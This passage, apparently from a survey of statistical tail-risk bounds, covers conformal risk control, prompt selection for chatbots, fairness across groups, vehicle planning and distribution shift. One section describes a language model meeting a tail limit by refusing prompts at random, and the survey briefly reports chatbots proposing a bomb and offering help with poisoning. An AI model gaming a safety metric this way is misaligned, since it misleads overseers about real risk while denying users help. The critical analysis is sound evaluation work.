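A bound that fails less often than the user requires is higher than it needs to be. For the 0.9-VaR of one model with 500 cases, X(470) fails about 0.1% of the time and X(462) fails 3.9% of the time. A user who accepts a 5% failure rate but uses X(470) therefore reports a loss eight places higher in the sorted list than necessary. When the user has a fixed target, the higher bound leads them to reject safe thresholds and choose one with longer predictions.

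The user cannot safely recover the difference by setting δ to 0.5, because the low failure rates come from three datasets, and the bound could fail at a rate close to δ on another loss distribution. To reduce the waste, the user needs a different method, either a scan, where the loss permits it, or a bound designed for the one measure that matters.

### Control on average

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold without any δ, by limiting the expected loss on the next case. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method takes the highest λ for which

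(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α.

In effect, the analyst adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. For n = 500, α = 0.1 and B = 1, a threshold passes if its sample mean is 0.098 or less. The simple Hoeffding bound at δ = 0.05 would require a sample mean of about 0.045 or less.

The proof, which Yeh and colleagues restate, starts from the assumption that the analyst knows the next case. Let λ′ be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. Reordering the cases does not change λ′. If the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss, which is at most α. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the next loss and uses B in its place, which can lower the chosen threshold but not raise it. No loss rises when the threshold is lowered, so the expected loss at the chosen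 threshold is also at most α.

The guarantee needs exchangeability, which makes the next case comparable with the calibration cases, and a one-directional loss, which makes the analyst's cautious substitute safe. It also requires the lowest threshold to meet the target, since the rule falls back on that threshold when no other passes.

Yeh and colleagues extend the method to a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

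R(X) = min over t of { t + E[φ(X − t)] }.

The penalty φ is convex and nondecreasing, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(x) ≥ x. Setting φ(x) = x gives the mean, and φ(x) = x₊/(1−β) gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. The analyst fixes t in advance, replaces each loss L with t + φ(L − t), and applies conformal risk control to the new losses. These losses are also monotone, and their expected value is at least as high as the risk measure, so keeping that expected value below α keeps the risk measure below α too.

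For the earlier sample of 450 zeros, 25 losses of 0.2 and 25 losses of 0.6, with β = 0.9, t = 0.2 and B = 1, the rule would accept the threshold that produced those losses if α is at least 0.42. This requirement is lower than Gaffke's 95% confidence bound on the population CVaR, which was 0.49. With B = 100, the rule requires an α of at least 2.4 and Gaffke's bound is 6.4, so the largest possible loss still affects the rule, but less than it affects Gaffke's bound.

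For CVaR, Yeh and colleagues can also relax the requirement that all losses move in the same direction. In their example, a battery operator buys and sells electricity according to a price forecast, and λ scales every trade between zero and its full size. Larger trades lose more money on bad days and earn more on good days, so the loss rises with λ on some days and falls on others. If t is at least the largest possible loss at the smallest λ, a loss that falls as λ rises never exceeds t. Its excess over t is always zero, so only the days on which the loss rises with λ affect the calculation.

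This gives a method for the CVaR of the next loss, a problem Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open. Yeh and colleagues call their bound "certain" to distinguish it from high-probability bounds. The term could mislead readers, because the guarantee holds only on average and the CVaR may exceed α for the calibration sample the analyst has.

A guarantee that holds only on average over calibrations is too weak for a hospital that calibrates a model once and then uses it for years. If the calibration sample is unlucky, every later patient there faces a higher risk, and lower risks at other hospitals do not help them. An average guarantee suits a company that recalibrates often and bears the total loss itself, because its good and bad calibrations can offset one another.

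Lowering the target could turn the average guarantee into a high-probability one, but the limit on the sample mean would be much stricter than the Hoeffding bound requires. By Markov's inequality, if the average risk is at most αδ, the risk exceeds α for at most a share δ of calibration samples. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the target falls to 0.005, and with 500 cases the sample mean would have to be 0.003 or less. The Hoeffding bound gives the same protection with a sample mean as high as 0.045.

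### Training a model for the limit

A model trained only for accuracy may need a very cautious threshold to meet a strict limit. Yeh and colleagues therefore propose conformal risk training, which makes choosing the threshold part of training. At each step, the algorithm splits a small batch of training cases in two, uses one half to choose λ by the rule above, and measures how well the model performs with that λ on the other half. It then adjusts the model to improve this performance, taking into account that changing the model also changes λ. After training, the analyst sets the final λ on fresh calibration data. The guarantee comes from this last step, so it holds even if training fails, though the model would then be less useful.

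They tested the method on marking polyps in images of the gut, using ten random splits of the data. The limit applied to the average share of polyp pixels missed, which is not a tail measure. The table gives the share of healthy pixels that each model wrongly marked.

| Limit on missed polyp pixels | Original model | Ordinary further training | Conformal risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 81% | 47% |
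| 5% | 52% | 58% | 39% |
| 10% | 26% | 29% | 15% |

Further ordinary training made little difference, so the gain came from training for the limit. The models trained for the limit did worse on cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities match the labels, so they may be less suitable for other uses.

The battery experiment did control CVaR, at levels from 0.9 to 0.99. Conformal risk training improved the average result, measured by combining profit with battery wear and spare capacity, by 7.2% to 22.6% over adjusting only λ. However, Yeh and colleagues did not know the largest possible loss. They set it to 100 at full trading because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded that figure. An electricity price spike could produce a larger loss, so the theorem does not give the operator a distribution-free guarantee.

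### Limits that a useless model can meet

A model can satisfy almost any tail limit without being useful. A classifier that lists all 80 categories for every photograph misses no objects, so the mean, VaR and CVaR of its loss are all zero. Bates and colleagues start their scan from such a setting. The original polyp model met the 1% limit but marked 84% of the healthy pixels, so a doctor would learn little from its markings.

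Something similar happened in one battery test when Yeh and colleagues moved t too far from its tuned value. The rule chose λ = 0, and the battery stopped trading. Its CVaR was zero, within the limit of 2, but it made no profit.

Refusals can have the same effect on a language model if each refusal has a loss of zero. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer, with a loss of 1, to 12% of prompts and has no loss on the rest. Its 0.9-VaR is 1. If it refuses a random quarter of prompts, harmful answers fall to 9% of prompts and its 0.9-VaR falls to 0, although the answers it still gives are no safer. Its 0.9-CVaR falls less, from 1 to 0.9, but would fall to 0.6 if the model refused a random half of prompts.

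Anyone who reports a tail bound should also report a measure of usefulness, such as the average length of the lists, the share of false alarms or the refusal rate. Shi and colleagues, for example, give set sizes for MS-COCO and Go Emotions. A user who also wants a guarantee on usefulness has to split δ between the two bounds.

An analyst can also build usefulness into the loss. Snell and colleagues' loss is 0.5 for a model that lists every category, so a guarantee below 0.5 rules that model out. But the combined loss depends on how the analyst weighs a missed object against a false alarm, and a reader cannot tell which one caused a high value.

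For refusals, the analyst can instead bound the tail among answered prompts only. In the example, random refusals would leave this measure at 1. The sample is smaller, because refusing 60% of 500 prompts leaves 200 answers. The scan is also no longer justified, because changing the refusal threshold changes which prompts are included, so the tail measure can rise or fall. The analyst then has to divide δ among the thresholds or test them in a fixed order.

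## Where tail bounds are most useful

A bound on a tail measure costs more than a bound on the mean. It takes more calibration cases, and meeting a strict limit often means longer predictions, more refusals or less profit. That price is worth paying when four conditions hold:

- Small losses on other cases cannot make up for a large one.
- The analyst can give each case a score that reflects how much harm it did.
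- The calibration cases resemble the cases in use.
- Harmful cases are common enough to appear in the calibration sample.

The harms that are most important to limit are often the rarest, so there may be too little data to bound the tail in the applications where a bound would be most useful.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose a self-driving car makes 55 decisions per journey, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. The 0.99-VaR per decision looks excellent, but 5.4% of journeys include a dangerous decision, so the 0.95-VaR per journey is as bad as it can be. The case should be the unit that suffers the harm, such as the patient instead of the scan, or the journey instead of the decision. Losses on separate journeys are also closer to independent than losses on successive decisions.

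### Choosing prompts for language models

The developer of a chatbot can generate thousands of responses and score them automatically, so large samples are easier to get than in medicine. Losses also don't cancel out across users, because a polite answer to one user doesn't help another who received an abusive one.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses tail bounds to choose a system prompt, the instructions that a developer adds to every user's message. The analyst runs each candidate prompt on the calibration messages, bounds the chosen risk measure and keeps the prompts whose bound is below α. The analyst splits δ across the candidates, so the bounds remain valid when the same data are used to pick the most helpful prompt that passes. The model's randomness setting must be the same in calibration and in use.

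Their main test used Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model, and messages that the AI developer Anthropic had published for training helpful and harmless chatbots. The loss was the score from Detoxify, a model that rates text for offensive language. The test used 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 calibration messages. The limit on the 0.925-VaR was 0.05, with δ = 0.05.

The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on test data, while the most helpful of the prompts that passed did not. The first prompt told the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second told it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. A developer could hardly have guessed from the wording which was safer. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot suggested a bomb under the first prompt and refused under the second, though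 this is a single example.

The limit does not cap the worst 7.5% of responses. The sample was large enough for a much stricter limit, because 3,500 cases are enough to bound quantiles up to about 0.998 for 20 prompts at once.

The loss is a bigger weakness, because Detoxify scored the response without the message that prompted it. In one example from Zollo and colleagues, a user asks how to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. The reply contains no offensive language, so a scorer of this kind could easily rate it as harmless. A tail bound on toxicity may therefore fail to limit dangerous answers, even though it limits rude ones.

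Zollo and colleagues also tested code generation with Code Llama 7B, using 500 calibration tasks. The loss was 0 if at least one of ten attempts passed all the tests, and 1 otherwise. They bounded only the mean, which is sensible for a yes/no loss. If a share p of tasks fail, the VaR is 0 or 1 and the CVaR is p/(1−β), capped at 1, so a bound on p also gives bounds on both. The framework also covers CVaR for other losses, but they don't bound it in any of the main experiments.

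These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. The tests demonstrate the method, but they don't show how toxic a current chatbot is. The tail is also harder to study in better models because harmful responses are rarer. If one response in 20 is harmful, 3,500 calibration messages produce about 175 harmful responses, but if one in 10,000 is harmful, about 70% of samples that size contain none.

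### Calibrating a machine score against human ratings

Automatic scores are cheap, but a developer may care more about what people find offensive, and people cannot rate every response before a user sees it. Chen and colleagues therefore use a sample of human ratings to set a cutoff on a machine score:

1. For each calibration prompt, generate many responses and obtain a human and a machine score for each.
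2. For a given cutoff λ, keep the responses whose machine score is below λ. The loss for that prompt is the worst human score among them, or 0 if none remain.
3. Raise λ from its lowest value for as long as the bound on the tail of this loss stays within α.
4. In use, generate responses until one has a machine score below λ, and show that one.

Raising λ can only add responses, so the loss never falls and the analyst can scan the cutoffs without dividing δ among them. The bound applies to the human ratings, so it remains valid even if the machine scores are poor, but the system then needs more attempts per answer. Suppose 5% of responses are toxic and the developer wants to exclude them all. If the scorer ranks them as the worst 5%, each answer takes about 1.05 attempts on average. If it scatters them over the worst 80% of its ranking, the developer has to reject that whole 80%, and each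 answer takes five attempts on average.

Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from a public collection and generated 40 responses to each with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They filtered the responses for quality and variety, keeping at most 32 per prompt. They calibrated on 6,000 prompts and tested on the other 4,000. The quantile levels were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35.

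The experiment used Detoxify scores in place of human ratings. The machine scores came from three copies of Detoxify retrained on skewed samples of comments, and their rank correlations with the "human" scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. All the bounding methods kept the CVaR on test prompts within the target, and they needed fewer attempts as the correlation rose. The L-statistic method needed the fewest.

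The experiment supports the argument about cost, but people may disagree with a machine differently from the way two versions of one model disagree with each other. A calibration of this size would take up to 192,000 human ratings, even with one rater per response.

Rank correlation can also be a misleading guide to how many responses must be removed to eliminate the most toxic ones. A scorer could rank every response correctly, except that it rates the most toxic 1% as the safest. Its rank correlation with the human scores would be about 0.94, well above any in the experiment, yet no cutoff could remove those toxic responses without removing everything else. A developer choosing between scorers should compare how well they rank the worst responses.

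The last step in the procedure also needs a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose only 1% of the responses to a prompt pass the cutoff, and all of those are toxic. If calibration samples 40 responses, all 40 would fail the cutoff about 67% of the time, giving a loss of 0. Without a limit, the deployed system would keep generating responses until a toxic one passed. The guarantee covers the deployed system only if it applies the same filter and declines to answer after the same number of failed attempts as in calibration.

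### Limits for each group of users

A tail bound for the whole population can leave a minority unprotected. If the 0.9-VaR is at most 0.2, every member of a group that makes up 9% of users could still have a loss of 1. CVaR is more protective. If the 0.9-CVaR is at most 0.3, no group with at least 10% of users has a mean loss above 0.3, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it.

To bound tail loss for smaller groups, the analyst needs calibration cases from each group and must divide δ among the bounds. With δ = 0.05 split equally among four groups, a bound on the 0.9-VaR requires at least 42 cases per group. If a group makes up 2% of users, getting 42 cases from it takes about 2,100 random draws from all users, so it is better to sample each group separately.

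Snell and colleagues propose using their curves to equalise a risk measure across groups. But equal bounds do not mean equal risks, because a smaller sample usually gives a higher bound even when two groups have the same loss distribution. With 500 cases, the bound on the 0.9-VaR covers 92.2% of a group's losses on average. With 50 cases, the bound is the second-largest loss in the sample and covers 96.1% on average.

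To bound the difference between two groups, the analyst needs a lower and an upper bound for each. The difference in medians, for example, is then at most the larger of two numbers: the first group's upper bound minus the second's lower bound, and the second's upper bound minus the first's lower bound.

Deng and colleagues applied this to a model that detects toxic online comments. They grouped the comments by the race and gender mentioned: black women, white women, black men and white men. The loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label. They chose among 50 settings of the model, and bounded the average of the groups' mean losses and the largest difference between the groups' slightly smoothed median losses.

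| Method | Mean loss, 100 per group | Difference in medians, 100 per group | Mean loss, 200 per group | Difference in medians, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | 0.368 | 0.909 | 0.322 | 0.970 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.345 | 0.075 | 0.312 | 0.007 |
| Optimised heights | 0.327 | 0.016 | 0.306 | 0.003 |
| Measured value | 0.204 | 0.00004 | 0.201 | 0.0001 |

The small differences in medians cannot show whether one group has more of the bad failures, because the model probably handles the typical comment almost perfectly in every group. The mean loss was about 0.2, but a separate bound for comments about black women put their median loss below 0.0004. Comparing tails would be more informative but needs more data. With 100 comments about black women, the best upper bound on the 0.75-CVaR was 0.855, and the maximum possible loss is 1.

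The third row of the table comes from a program that adjusts the heights of the curve to tighten the bound on the chosen measure, then lowers them all until the failure probability is at most δ. The program's objective includes the sorted losses. If these are the calibration losses, the guarantee no longer follows, because the formula for the failure probability assumes the heights were fixed in advance. The analyst should optimise the heights on separate data.

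### Measures of inequality

When nobody has recorded group membership, an analyst can still measure how unevenly losses are distributed across individuals. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, is half the average difference between two random losses, divided by the mean loss. It is 0 when all losses are equal and approaches 1 when a few cases account for all the loss. For the ten photographs it is 0.67. The steady and erratic classifiers from the second section have the same mean loss, but their Gini coefficients are 0.33 and 0.94.

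In terms of quantiles,

G = 2 ∫₀¹ p F⁻¹(p) dp / ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dp − 1.

The quantiles appear in both the numerator and the denominator of G. An upper bound on G therefore requires upper bounds on the quantiles in the numerator and lower bounds on those in the denominator, which means bounding the loss CDF from both above and below.

Deng and colleagues obtain the second curve by reflecting the first, replacing u with 1 − u as described earlier. The lower bound b_{n−i+1} on F at X(n−i+1) therefore gives an upper bound of 1 − b_{n−i+1} on F just below X(i).

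They suggest that this avoids dividing δ between the curves, but it does not. With one calibration loss and δ = 0.05, the lower curve holds when the uniform draw is at least 0.05, and the upper curve holds when it is at most 0.95. Both hold only 90% of the time. For 95% confidence in both, the analyst should compute the lower curve at δ = 0.025 and reflect that. (The printed formula for the upper curve is also off by one place. Between X(i) and X(i+1), the valid height is 1 − b_{n−i}.)

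The Gini bound is very loose in small samples because it divides the highest possible numerator by the lowest possible denominator, and no single distribution has both. For the ten photographs, the Berk-Jones heights give an upper bound of about 24, although a Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1.

A terrible model can also have a low Gini coefficient. If the erratic classifier missed half the objects in the photographs it now handles perfectly, its Gini coefficient would fall from 0.94 to 0.05, even though its loss would not fall on any photograph. For losses between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the coefficient cannot exceed 1 − μ, so a model with a high enough mean loss can meet any Gini limit.

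In a medical test by Zollo and colleagues, Falcon 40B, a 2023 model, summarised patients' questions for doctors. The test used 500 calibration questions and a limit of 0.33 on the Gini coefficient of the losses. Any prompt with a mean loss of 0.67 or more has a Gini coefficient within that limit, however its errors are distributed, so a prompt can pass despite a high average loss. Zollo and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing the prompt with the best average score among those that pass. Compared with choosing by average score alone, this made the losses more equal but lowered average quality.

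Their loss compares the words of each summary with those of a reference summary, which is a weak test of medical accuracy. In one of their printed examples, a patient asks about drinking alcohol while taking ampicillin, but the reference summary mentions amoxicillin instead. A model that correctly wrote "ampicillin" would get a worse score as a result.

Deng and colleagues add 0.2 times the Gini coefficient to the mean loss instead of limiting the coefficient alone. With 2,500 calibration images, they used this sum to choose a threshold for identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell had received. The losses were more equal than with a threshold chosen by the mean alone. In a film-recommendation test with 2,000 calibration samples, they used a related measure, the Atkinson index. The setting with the smaller bound on that index distributed losses more evenly across users, including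 within age and gender groups that the calculation had not used. The film test is closer to the intended use because users, unlike cell images, have some claim to equal service.

### Planning, medicine and power systems

Earlier safe journeys do not offset the loss from a collision, so vehicle planning meets the first condition. In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (June 2026), Eom and Ersal applied a tail limit to a simulated vehicle that steers around obstacles. The planner predicts where an obstacle will be and adds a safety buffer λ around it. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, minus λ, and they choose λ to keep the 0.9-CVaR of this loss at or below zero.

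Suppose the obstacle has radius R and the vehicle stays at least R + λ from the obstacle's predicted position. The loss is the prediction error minus λ. By the triangle inequality, the vehicle's depth inside the obstacle is at most this loss, counting clearance as negative depth. So if the CVaR of the loss is at most zero, the CVaR of the depth is too. Some cases in the worst tenth can still be collisions if the others in that tenth have enough clearance to balance them.

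In the main test, the obstacle moved towards the vehicle, and the planner's predictions were wrong by half a metre in each direction. Eom and Ersal used 1,000 paths for calibration and compared their method with a planner that estimated CVaR from its own biased predictions:

| 1,000 simulated runs | Biased planner | With calibrated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
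| Runs that broke the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Average planning time | 105 ms | 50 ms |

The comparison favours the new method, because only its planner had access to 1,000 examples of the true errors. An engineer with the same data could correct the bias. In a second test with stationary obstacles, the predictions were wrong by a metre in each direction on average, and the buffer was 2.25 metres around obstacles with a radius of 2 metres. A rough calculation suggests that, after correcting the average error, a buffer of about 1.1 metres would have been enough.

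The guarantee is also weaker than "distribution-free" suggests. The theory requires the exact loss CDF, but the software estimates it from 100 further cases, and the guarantee is an average over all obstacle paths. This is why 6% of runs could still break the limit. The method is also more complicated than necessary for this loss. Changing λ shifts every loss by the same amount, so the smallest safe buffer is the CVaR of the prediction error. An analyst could get a finite-sample guarantee for the population by using Gaffke's bound with a fixed t, described earlier.

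Eom and Ersal leave tests on real vehicles to future work. Even in simulation, 1,000 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and a rate that high would be far too high for a car on public roads.

In the battery study by Yeh and colleagues, the software set each day's trades from a 24-hour price forecast. With the CVaR limit at 2, protecting against rarer losses reduced the average performance score from 8.6 at β = 0.9 to 4.3 at β = 0.95 and 1.8 at β = 0.99.

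The reward halved between the first two levels because the bound doubled. The tuned value of t was zero at both levels, so the bound was the average positive loss divided by 1−β. Halving 1−β doubles this bound, and the operator has to halve every trade to get back under the limit. The measured CVaR was 1.6 at both levels, so the operator earned half the reward for the same measured tail risk, over a smaller tail.

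The results come from historical prices, and the battery application meets only some of the conditions. Losses in money are easy to measure, but successive days are not independent, and a crisis in the energy market may be very different from the calibration period.

In medicine, the difficulty is often choosing the loss. The earlier polyp experiments by Yeh and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues scored each stored image by the share of polyp pixels the model missed. If an image shows a large polyp and a small one, a model that overlooks the small one may miss 5% of the polyp pixels, while a model that finds both but trims their edges may miss 10%. The second model is more useful to the patient but has the higher loss. A loss based on whole polyps would suit a tail bound better.

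The language-model, fairness, planning and battery results above all come from public datasets, historical data or simulation. They show that the calculations work, but not that a tail bound has prevented harm in everyday use. Snell and colleagues hope that developers will use their curves to answer regulators' questions. A regulator given such a bound would need to know exactly which loss, β and δ the developer chose, how it collected the calibration cases and how many candidates it tried. A careless or dishonest choice of any of these could make a poor system pass.

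### A million queries a day

Suppose a chatbot answers a million queries a day, and its developer has a valid bound on the 0.999-VaR of the harm per response. Up to 0.1% of responses, or 1,000 a day and 365,000 a year, may still cause more harm than the bound. If the developer could also show that the 0.999-CVaR is at most c, the total harm from the worst 1,000 responses would average at most 1,000c a day.

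To reduce the 1,000 to one a day, the developer would have to bound the 0.999999-quantile, which takes about 3 million calibration responses. Reducing it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion responses, or three years of traffic. It would take three years at any query volume, because an analyst needs about three periods without an event to show with 95% confidence that the event happens at most once per period on average.

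The developer would also have to score all those responses accurately. If a scorer wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day, which would obscure a true failure rate of one a day. At high quantile levels, the scorer's accuracy can therefore be a tighter constraint than the number of responses.

### One-off catastrophes

Suppose an automated controller completes 10,000 test runs of a chemical process without an explosion. With 95% confidence, the chance of an explosion is at most 0.03% per run. A plant that makes 1,000 runs a year could still have a 26% chance of an explosion each year. If an explosion costs £1 billion, any valid 95% upper bound on the 0.9-CVaR after those tests must be at least about £3 million per run, even though every observed loss was zero.

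These figures still rule out a controller that causes an explosion in one run out of 1,000, but they cannot rule out a rate of one in 100,000, which would also be unacceptable for many plants.

The engineers can learn more from less serious events that occur more often. For example, they can bound how often the pressure passes a warning level and how far above it the pressure goes. To estimate the probability of an explosion from these bounds, they need a model that links high pressure to explosions. The estimate is then only as reliable as that model and is no longer distribution-free.

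Some catastrophes have no sample of comparable cases. If the same software fault could shut down every battery on a power grid at once, a thousand batteries operating safely for a year are not a thousand independent tests of that event. They all share the fault, so their records provide little evidence about a trigger none of them has yet encountered.

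## When use differs from the calibration sample

The bounds in earlier sections hold only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. Changes in the population harm tail bounds more than mean bounds, because a few new bad cases can exceed the small share that a tail bound allows for.

### A small share of new cases

Suppose a share η of deployed cases comes from a new source with loss CDF H, and the rest still follow the calibration population's CDF, F. The deployed CDF is

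G(x) = (1−η)F(x) + ηH(x) ≥ (1−η)F(x).

A valid bound b on the β-VaR has F(b) ≥ β, so G(b) ≥ (1−η)β. The analyst cannot claim more, because all the new cases may have losses above b. With β = 0.99 and η = 0.02, the guaranteed level falls to 0.9702, so the maximum share of cases with losses above b rises from 1% to 2.98%.

For losses between 0 and 1, the same change raises the mean by at most 0.02. A mean bound of 0.05 becomes 0.069. A bound of 0.001 becomes 0.021, which is a much larger proportional increase, but the new bound is still informative. But the only safe bound on the deployed 0.99-VaR is 1, because the new cases alone outnumber the worst 1%.

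Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give a general form of this comparison. If two loss CDFs differ by at most d at every point and losses lie between 0 and D, the means differ by at most Dd and the CVaRs by at most Dd/(1−β). VaR has no such limit. For losses between 0 and 1, 2% of new cases can therefore have these effects:

| Measure | Largest possible rise |
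|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 |
| 0.9-CVaR | 0.2 |
| 0.99-CVaR | 1 |
| 0.9-VaR | 1 |

The last row applies to a model with a loss of 0 on 91% of cases and 1 on the rest. If the new cases all have a loss of 1, the share of zeros falls to 89.2% and the 0.9-VaR rises from 0 to 1.

An analyst who knows an upper limit on η can compensate by bounding a higher quantile of the calibration population, at level β/(1−η). For β = 0.9 and η = 0.02, that level is 0.918, and with 500 cases and δ = 0.05 the bound moves from X(462) to X(470). This correction works only if η is below 1−β. For β = 0.99 and the same η, the required level would be 1.01, which is impossible. The analyst cannot learn from the calibration sample what η will be.

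*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) also allows for small changes to all the other cases, such as sensor noise. Its model has two parameters, the share ρ of cases that may change arbitrarily and the distance that the rest may move. *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains that the analyst then raises the quantile level by ρ and adds ε, the largest loss increase that a small move can cause, to the resulting quantile. For β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.02, the level is 0.92, slightly above 0.918 because the changed cases may all replace cases with low losses. The distance is hard to set for a language model because changing one word in a message can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

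The reverse mistake, calibrating on cases that never occur in use, is much less dangerous. Suppose such cases make up 2% of the calibration population. Then at most 1%/0.98, or 1.02%, of deployed cases will exceed a valid 0.99-VaR bound for that mixed population. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves the matching result for conformal prediction. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) notes that the unadjusted guarantee covers only new cases from the contaminated mixture. The extra cases may make the bound much too high, and according to *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026), shifts of this kind need not disappear as the sample grows. Still, an analyst who is unsure whether an unusual type of case will occur in use can protect the guarantee by including some in the calibration sample.

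### Reweighting when only the inputs change

The analyst can do better with data on the new inputs. Suppose an engineer calibrates a vision system on 90% daytime images and 10% night images, but drivers use it at night half the time. If the losses on day images and on night images have not changed, only the mix of day and night differs, which is called covariate shift.

The correction gives each calibration case a weight w equal to the frequency of its input in use divided by its frequency in calibration. Here, night images have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and day images 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The reweighted estimate of the deployed loss CDF is

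F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{Xᵢ ≤ t},

where the last factor is 1 if the i-th loss is at most t and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the loss exceeds 0.4 on 2% of day images and 15% of night images. If 10% of the calibration population is night images, the loss exceeds 0.4 on 3.3% of that population, so 0.4 looks like a safe bound on the 0.95-VaR. In use, where half the images are taken at night, 8.5% of cases exceed it. Reweighting corrects this only if the weights are right. An engineer who believes that 20% of use is at night would calculate 4.6% and still wrongly accept 0.4.

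Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use rejection sampling to turn the weights into a finite-sample guarantee. The analyst keeps each calibration case with probability w/b, where b is the largest possible weight. The kept cases are independent draws from the new population, so the earlier bounds apply to them. On average, n/b cases remain. In the example, that is about 100 of the 500 images, including all 50 night images and about a ninth of the 450 day images. With exactly 100 left, the bound on the 0.9-VaR is the 96th smallest loss, which covers 95% of future losses on average, compared with 92.2% for X(462) out of 500.

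Using all the weighted cases wastes less data. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) shows that the average squared weight determines the main sampling error. That average is 2.78 here, so the 500 images are about as informative as 180 unweighted ones. The largest weight still matters for finite-sample guarantees, and the error term in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) grows in proportion to it. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves a general lower bound on the error of any estimate of the new CDF, and reweighting matches that bound up to a constant factor.

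The method breaks down when a few cases carry much of the weight. Suppose one type of input makes up 1% of calibration cases and 30% of use. In a typical sample of 500, five cases then carry 30% of the weight, and rejection sampling leaves about 17 cases, fewer than the 29 needed to bound the 0.9-VaR. If the model fails on 40% of these inputs, at least 12% of deployed cases are failures. But there is about an 8% chance that all five calibration cases are successes, and the reweighted sample would then contain none of these failures. Collecting more cases of that type would be better. If a type of input never occurs in the calibration population, no weight can represent it, and the analyst has to count it in η.

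Estimated weights also need an allowance for error. Park and colleagues compute an interval for each weight and use the least favourable value in it, which is the top for cases the model gets wrong and the bottom for those it gets right. They tested this on DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. They calibrated on 50,000 images in all styles, then used the system on one style at a time. They aimed for prediction sets that miss the correct category at most 10% of the time, with δ = 0.00001. The table gives the average share missed over 100 trials, then the average number of categories per set.

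| Style in use | Ignoring the change | Estimated weights, no allowance for error | Weight intervals | Largest weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 14.2%, 13 | 10.5%, 26 | 7.8%, 40 | 2.0%, 142 |
| Painting | 15.9%, 15 | 10.3%, 35 | 7.6%, 53 | 2.5%, 125 |
| Quick drawing | 6.9%, 6 | 8.7%, 4 | 6.7%, 6 | 2.1%, 24 |
| Infographic | 36.3%, 36 | 10.7%, 177 | 7.8%, 216 | 0.0%, 345 |

Estimated weights corrected most of the error but still missed the target on three of these styles. The intervals met it every time but produced larger sets. For infographics, the average set contained 216 of the 345 categories, too many to be of much use. The last method assumes that every error could have the largest weight, and for infographics it listed every category. The intervals assume that input frequencies vary smoothly, and Park and colleagues leave a rigorous way to choose the degree of smoothness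 to future work.

### The correction in Prompt Risk Control

Zollo and colleagues adapt this method to bound the whole loss CDF, so that a developer can choose a prompt for users whose messages differ from the calibration messages. The developer needs scored responses to the old messages but only the text of the new ones:

1. Train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, and use it to compute an interval for each weight. All the intervals hold together with probability at least 1−δ_w.
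2. Take the midpoint of each interval as the weight, and use rejection sampling to select scored cases.
3. Compute a lower bound on the loss CDF from the selected cases, as before, with failure probability δ.
4. Let ε be the width of the widest interval. If ε is below 1, subtract ε/(1−ε) from the whole curve, replace negative heights with zero, and compute the risk measure from the result.

(The printed formula for the last step takes the minimum of the lowered curve and zero. It should take the maximum, because the minimum would never give a positive height.)

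The assumption that only the inputs change is unusually plausible for a chatbot. If the model and its settings stay the same, the distribution of its responses to a given message does too. The assumption fails if the provider updates the model without telling the developer. It is less plausible in medicine, where a new scanner or treatment can change what the same image means.

Zollo and colleagues tested the correction with 40,000 scored messages from ordinary chatbot data and 38,961 unscored messages from people who were trying to provoke harmful answers. They used 20% of each set to train the classifier, and set δ and δ_w to 0.05 each. For a single prompt chosen beforehand, they bounded the median toxicity:

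| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the change | 0.00078 |
| Corrected bound | 0.01541 |
| Measured on new messages | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was about 6% too low. The corrected bound held but was nearly 19 times the measured value. A developer might accept that gap because all three numbers are tiny, but the median doesn't measure the worst responses to hostile messages.

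The correction would be much harder to use in the tail because it lowers the curve by the same amount everywhere, like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band. Even before allowing for sampling error, a useful bound on the 0.9-VaR requires ε below 0.091, and one on the 0.99-VaR requires ε below 0.0099. Subtracting ε/(2−ε) would be enough, since the midpoint is wrong by at most half the width of the interval, and this would roughly double the permitted width. The developer would still need to know every weight to within about 0.01 to bound the 0.99-VaR.

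### Adjusting the system as losses arrive

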